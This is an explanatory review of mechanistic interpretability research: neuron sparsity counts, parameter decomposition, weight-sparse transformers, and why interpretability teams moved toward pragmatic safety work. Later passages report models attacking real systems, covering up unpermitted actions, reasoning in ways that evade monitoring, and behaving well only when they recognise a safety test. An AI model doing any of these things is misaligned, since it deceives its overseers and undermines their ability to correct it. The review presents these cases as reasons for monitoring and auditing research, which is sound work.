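All of Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, the group found how many neurons it had to keep on each token so that the loss rose by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other families of dense models, which have no separate experts, showed the same trend:

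| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading 286,000 one-line descriptions at one per second would take more than three days, and the next token may need different neurons.

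Goodfire's figure was low partly because it left out the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token. Goodfire had deleted none of these neurons, so when inneratom-ai counted them, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. The group could reduce it to 12% by ranking all the neurons together.

The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If an expert receives only French text, all its neurons will seem to be about French. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a simple clustering program instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends less on what the token is, so the result may differ there.

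These numbers don't contradict Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons, because those circuits had to preserve only the choice between two forms of a verb, while the 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's predictions in general. The numbers also don't refute Cammarata's estimate, since inneratom-ai counted neurons without labelling them. The group says it is working on a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

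### Objections to the return to neurons

MIT Technology Review collected reactions to Cammarata's essay in October. According to the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. The first objection is now somewhat weaker, because Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, published their measurements the following month. The second still applies if the underlying problem is how neurons work together, since labelling individual neurons is only a first step.

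The same summary reports an objection from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The gap between 90% and 0.01% partly reflects different standards. Cammarata counts neurons that someone can describe, while Hilton's organisation asks whether an explanation accounts for how well the model performs. By that standard, his colleagues have not fully explained a network with 432 parameters.

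Nanda found the work interesting, but it did not significantly change his view of the big picture. His team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025. Anthropic's team has made a similar move, which Lindsey (2026) reported on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations. Both changes make sense whether or not neurons are readable, because the teams are responding partly to problems that can't wait for a complete account.

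Another criticism concerns the texts used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a good explanation should predict what a model will do in new situations better than someone who simply reads the prompt. testingthewaters asks Goodfire to try nonsense text, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that seems to be about Colorado in ordinary prose might behave differently on these texts, and developers most need a warning when prompts are unusual.

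Cammarata has conceded some of this. According to the news summary, he said some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Describing neurons and understanding the computation

Even with perfect descriptions of both hidden neurons in the XOR network, a reader needs the output weights to know how the neurons combine and which function the network computes. The output f = h1 − 2·h2 gives XOR. With the same hidden neurons and the same threshold of 0.5, f = h1 − h2 would make the network answer 1 whenever at least one input is on.

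Adding that information is easy with two neurons, but in a large model thousands of neurons contribute to each prediction, and their effects can reinforce or cancel each other. Even in the small networks for modular addition, researchers agreed about the circles but not about the algorithm.

Small errors in the descriptions also add up, as Hilton's colleagues found with the 432-parameter network. In Tigges and colleagues' test, activations predicted from a neuron's description repaired 73% of the damage, but the rest of the model supplied exact values. If predictions replaced the activations of thousands of neurons at once, errors in earlier neurons would give later ones slightly wrong inputs. Measuring the loss after such a replacement would show how much of the computation the descriptions capture.

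Descriptions can still be useful without that. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then tried them on safety tasks. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with them worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. The neurons helped show that most of the tested methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

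## Decomposing weights, training for readability and partial understanding

Describing neurons doesn't explain the weights that connect them. Single weights are hard to explain because their effects overlap. To get around this, some researchers regroup the weights of a trained network into parts that have effects of their own, while others change the training so that each neuron has only a few connections. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have turned to narrower questions that they can answer without fully explaining the network.

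### Splitting the weights into components

A network that has learned that the sky is blue may store this fact in many neurons across several layers, and the weights involved may serve other purposes too. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that the fact should still correspond to a single list of numbers, with one entry for every weight in the network. Subtracting this list from the weights would remove the fact but make no difference on inputs that don't involve it. They call such a list a parameter component, and they look for a set of components that add up to the trained weights θ:

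θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

We can split the XOR network this way by putting the weights of h1 in one component and those of h2 in another. The network needs neither component on (0, 0), since f is zero without them. It needs only the first on (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both on (1, 1).

Infinitely many other splits add up to the same weights, because we can add any list of numbers to P₁ and subtract it from P₂. Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, chooses among them by minimising a weighted sum of three losses. One of these, the faithfulness loss, is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. Matching the weights is stricter than matching the network's behaviour, since different weights can compute the same function.

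The minimality loss measures whether a few components are enough for each input. The program first estimates how much each component contributes. Trying every combination of deletions would take too long, so it multiplies each entry of the component by the slope of the output with respect to that weight, and adds up the products. For h2's component in the XOR network, counting the bias as part of it, the estimate is 0 on (0, 1), which is correct. On (1, 1) it is −4, although the component really contributes −2. The slopes overstate the effect because the component includes weights on both sides of the neuron, which multiply each other. The program then keeps the k components with the largest estimates, runs the network on their sum alone, and compares the outputs:

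D( f(x; θ), f(x; sum of the top k components) )

where D is a measure of the distance between two outputs.

These two losses would both be zero if one component contained all of θ, so the simplicity loss penalises overly complex components. A table of weights has rank 1 if every output is a fixed multiple of the same weighted sum of the inputs. Any table can be written as a sum of rank-1 tables, whose strengths are its singular values λ₁, λ₂, …. The loss adds up λ^p over the singular values of all the tables in the active components, with p between 0 and 1. If p is 0.5, one singular value of 1 adds 1 to the loss, while four of 0.25 add 2, so training favours components of low rank.

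### Toy networks with known components

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose expected components they had worked out in advance. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers, then reconstructs them, much like the cat, car and boat example. Each column of its weight table handles one input, so the columns are the natural components. The method found components that pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but were only 89% as long. For a network that compresses 40 inputs into ten numbers, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were 94% as long. Training was less reliable on the smaller network and worked only after an adjustment that didn't help elsewhere.

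Another network had to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 hidden neurons. It has too few neurons for each function to have its own, so a neuron-by-neuron description would mix the functions. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions. To check them, Braun and colleagues deleted half the components and ran the network. The error rose only slightly when they kept the components for the active inputs, and much more when they deleted those too. However, some components also contained part of a second function, more often in a version of the network that split the 50 neurons between two layers.

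These results show that overlapping weights can have separable effects, at least when a network was built to do separate things. Applying the method to a language model would take a great deal of memory and computation. Each component is as large as the whole network, so splitting GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, into 10,000 components would require 1.24 trillion numbers. The estimates also need a separate calculation for every output, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary.

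### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced a cheaper method later in 2025. Stochastic parameter decomposition splits each weight table W separately into rank-1 components:

W = u₁·v₁ᵀ + u₂·v₂ᵀ + … + u_C·v_Cᵀ

For a table of 768 × 768 weights, a component then takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. Since every component has rank 1, the method needs no separate simplicity loss. A mechanism that spans several tables appears as several components, which a researcher has to group afterwards.

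The method also replaces the estimates from slopes. Small additional networks learn to predict each component's causal importance g on a given input, from 0 (the network doesn't need it) to 1 (it has to be fully present). The program draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each component and multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

A component with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. For example, one component of the XOR network is the part of its first table that supplies h2's input weights. If we multiply this component by m, h2 becomes ReLU(m − 1) on (0, 1). That is zero for every m up to 1, so the component's importance, g, can be 0. On (1, 1), h2 becomes ReLU(2m − 1). If m were 0.75, h2 would fall to 0.5 and f would rise from 0 to 1, so g has to be 1.

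The training objective keeps the faithfulness loss and adds the average difference between the original output and the output with these random multipliers. It includes this difference twice, once with all the tables altered and once with only one table altered at a time. A final term sums g^p over the components, which pushes the importances down. Random multipliers make this a harder test than keeping the top k, because the output has to stay the same however much of the unneeded components remains. This means no component can work only when others are absent.

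Bushnaq and his co-authors reported that the method was less sensitive to its settings, no longer produced components that were too short, and worked on slightly larger toy models. In November 2025 Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs adapted it to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model that continues repeated sequences, and found components for concepts such as golf and basketball in GPT-2 small, a real language model. Explaining all the components in GPT-2 small would be much harder than finding some meaningful ones, and Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many parameters.

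### Whether the components are unique

A decomposition would be a better answer to the problem of competing explanations if only one set of components minimised the objective. In the XOR network, whether we count one mechanism or two depends on p, a setting that the researcher chooses. Both hidden neurons receive the same sum, x1 + x2, so the first table has rank 1 even before we split it. We can therefore compare the split into two neurons with a single component that contains the whole network. With p = 0.5, the simplicity penalty over the four inputs totals 8.7 for the whole network and 9.2 for the split. With p = 0.9, the totals are 11.8 and 10.3, so the split has the lower penalty.

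Two decompositions can also have equal penalties on the same data. Suppose a layer copies two numbers without changing them. We can split it into one component for each number, or into one that carries their sum and another that carries their difference. If only one number is non-zero at a time, the first split uses one component on each input and the second uses two. If both numbers vary freely, either split uses both components on almost every input, so the penalties are equal. Decomposing the same model from several seeds, as Paulo and Belrose did with sparse autoencoders, would show how much this matters in practice.

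### Transformers with few connections

Researchers can train a network to use fewer weights instead of separating overlapping weights after training. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with transformers trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Training starts with all the weights in use. After each step, the program keeps only the largest weights in every table and sets the rest to zero, and the share it keeps shrinks as training goes on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. The program also allows only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero.

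A sparse network can have wide layers without having more connections. Suppose two layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 weights between them. If we widen both layers to 1,000 neurons and still allow only 10,000 non-zero weights, each neuron in the second layer has ten incoming connections on average instead of 100. Fewer paths then run through any one neuron, and the network has more neurons to divide its concepts among.

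To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network held at its average activations. They required an average loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Deleting a circuit's parts from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

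The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a reader might have been able to find the circuit without knowing the task.

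### Predicting a failure from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding tokens. A second head checks whether this average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. The flaw in this method is that the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list.

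The circuit let the researchers predict mistakes on new kinds of input, which is stronger evidence than a plausible description. They tested the full model, so the failures weren't caused by removing everything outside the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar method.

Even these circuits took work to understand. Gao and colleagues picked tasks that looked simple, but still spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined closely. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the diagram have another 1,217. The researchers thought the circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task. They understood only part of the computation in their third example, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

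### The cost of sparse training

For a network of fixed size, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But Gao and colleagues could not yet keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Better programming could reduce the gap, but the researchers don't expect sparse models to ever be as efficient as dense ones, or this method to produce a readable frontier model.

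They also tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the two to perform corresponding computations at each layer, and additional networks called bridges translated activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's representation of quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar edit to the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that a concept in the sparse model can have a counterpart in the dense model, but not that every computation in the dense model has a counterpart in the sparse one.

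A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights in Gao and colleagues' coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had explanations of their own, far more than in the dense ones. The paper counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes a combined percentage misleading. In a model with one non-zero weight in 1,000, 99.9% of weights would count as interpretable even if nobody could explain any of the non-zero ones. The result for non-zero weights is more informative and suggests that sparse training can give some single weights a definite function. The paper adds that its method could work on dense models if researchers found a better way to divide up their parameters, which parameter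 decomposition is meant to provide.

Sparse training resembles Rudin's proposal to build readable models from the start, but training still determines what the connections do, and the optimization problem is still non-convex. A small circuit also may not be the only one that can perform a task, and retraining from another seed might produce a different one.

### Understanding the training recipe

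Some researchers doubt that a readable account of the weights is the right goal. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a few screens of code can define a network and its training. People in the field understand this code and can teach it, but nobody understands the millions of resulting weights as well. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should try to understand the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and let the data supply the details.

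Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires a compact description, and that some skills may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. No such list exists for Go. People have written many books of advice, but any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's game. Recognising everyday objects is also hard to compress, because it draws on facts that no general principle would let us derive, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often carry them. In 2019, the smallest networks that could classify ImageNet photographs well had around 100,000 free parameters. A person could read that many numbers in 28 hours, but Lillicrap and Kording stress that even these compressed networks made no sense to people.

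They also value the recipe because a person who understands it can change the architecture or apply it to a new problem, while a finished set of weights is of little use outside its original task. They want neuroscientists likewise to study how brains learn instead of trying to describe every learned connection. They consider the objection that physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom, but reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

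In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a similar case against mechanistic interpretability. They argued that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand, and recommended studying higher-level patterns in its activations.

One problem with Lillicrap and Kording's proposal is that the same recipe can produce models that behave differently, as it did with McCoy's 100 copies of BERT. Someone choosing among the copies could not learn from the recipe which shortcuts each one had picked up. Understanding the training code also does not remove what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity.

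The argument from compression also applies better to a whole model than to each of its abilities. No short text could contain all the facts about balloons stored in a language model, but a few sentences can explain how the sparse model closes a string. Some networks also become simpler as they learn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and, much later, suddenly starts answering new ones correctly. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at that point. The standard example is modular addition, where a formula can replace the whole table of sums. Lillicrap and Kording would expect this in a simple domain, and they allow that researchers may one day find a compact language for describing trained networks. The disagreement is mostly about how much of a large model consists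 of general methods and how much consists of separate facts.

### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break networks into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. According to Lindsey, it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on monitoring models for unverbalised misaligned intentions and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

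One reason for the change was that Claude and other models had recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation had influenced it. The team also wants to predict how a change in training will affect a model's later behaviour. Another concern is that models can reason without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

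One of the team's tools uses activations without tracing a whole computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents with this tool also did better than those without it on a benchmark that required them to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

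A description like this gives an auditor something to investigate, but it doesn't explain how the network produced the activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful or understandable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. If a belief doesn't appear in the descriptions, the model may still have it.

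Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced its own change of approach a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team picks safety problems where its skills give it an advantage and tests its progress by experiment. The team had already reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after simpler classifiers did better at detecting harmful requests.

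In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Anthropic had noticed that the model often recognised safety tests as tests, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. When researchers suppressed the activations associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often. They learned something important about the test results without knowing what most of the model's weights do.

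### Researchers who still want a complete account

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), completely reverse-engineering a network would require researchers to divide it into parts, describe what each part does, and then check the descriptions against the network's behaviour. Each step remains difficult. Researchers may divide the network in the wrong places, describe a part from too few examples, or accept a description that fails on new inputs. Lindsey and Nanda were among the paper's many co-authors, and both their teams changed direction within two years of its publication.

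Other groups continue to work on the agenda, but they disagree about how to divide up a network. Parameter decomposition is one attempt. Cammarata would keep the neurons as they are and have AI agents run experiments on them at a scale people couldn't manage. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field lacks a clear idea of what a circuit is. Its author set out to describe circuits as units that compete and survive during training, but came to think that the main problem was deciding where one circuit ends and another begins, which had looked like a technical detail.

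Supporters of a complete account worry that the more practical work won't be enough. A commenter on DeepMind's post complained that large parts of AI safety research no longer try to solve misalignment, and saw the team's change as another step in that direction, though a more principled one than most. Practical tools can find a problem in a model, but a developer who wants to rule out hidden goals needs to know that the explanation leaves out nothing important. The case for the practical approach is that developers are already releasing models that need monitoring, and nobody knows when a complete account of one will be possible.

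The two approaches share people and methods. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, and lists Lee Sharkey, who helped to develop parameter decomposition, among the people associated with that work. Because explaining everything a frontier model does would be too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest a compromise in which researchers train a sparse model with bridges to the frontier model on a narrow set of situations, such as those involving deception or refusals. This would give them a detailed account of the behaviour that matters most for safety, while leaving most of the network unexplained.
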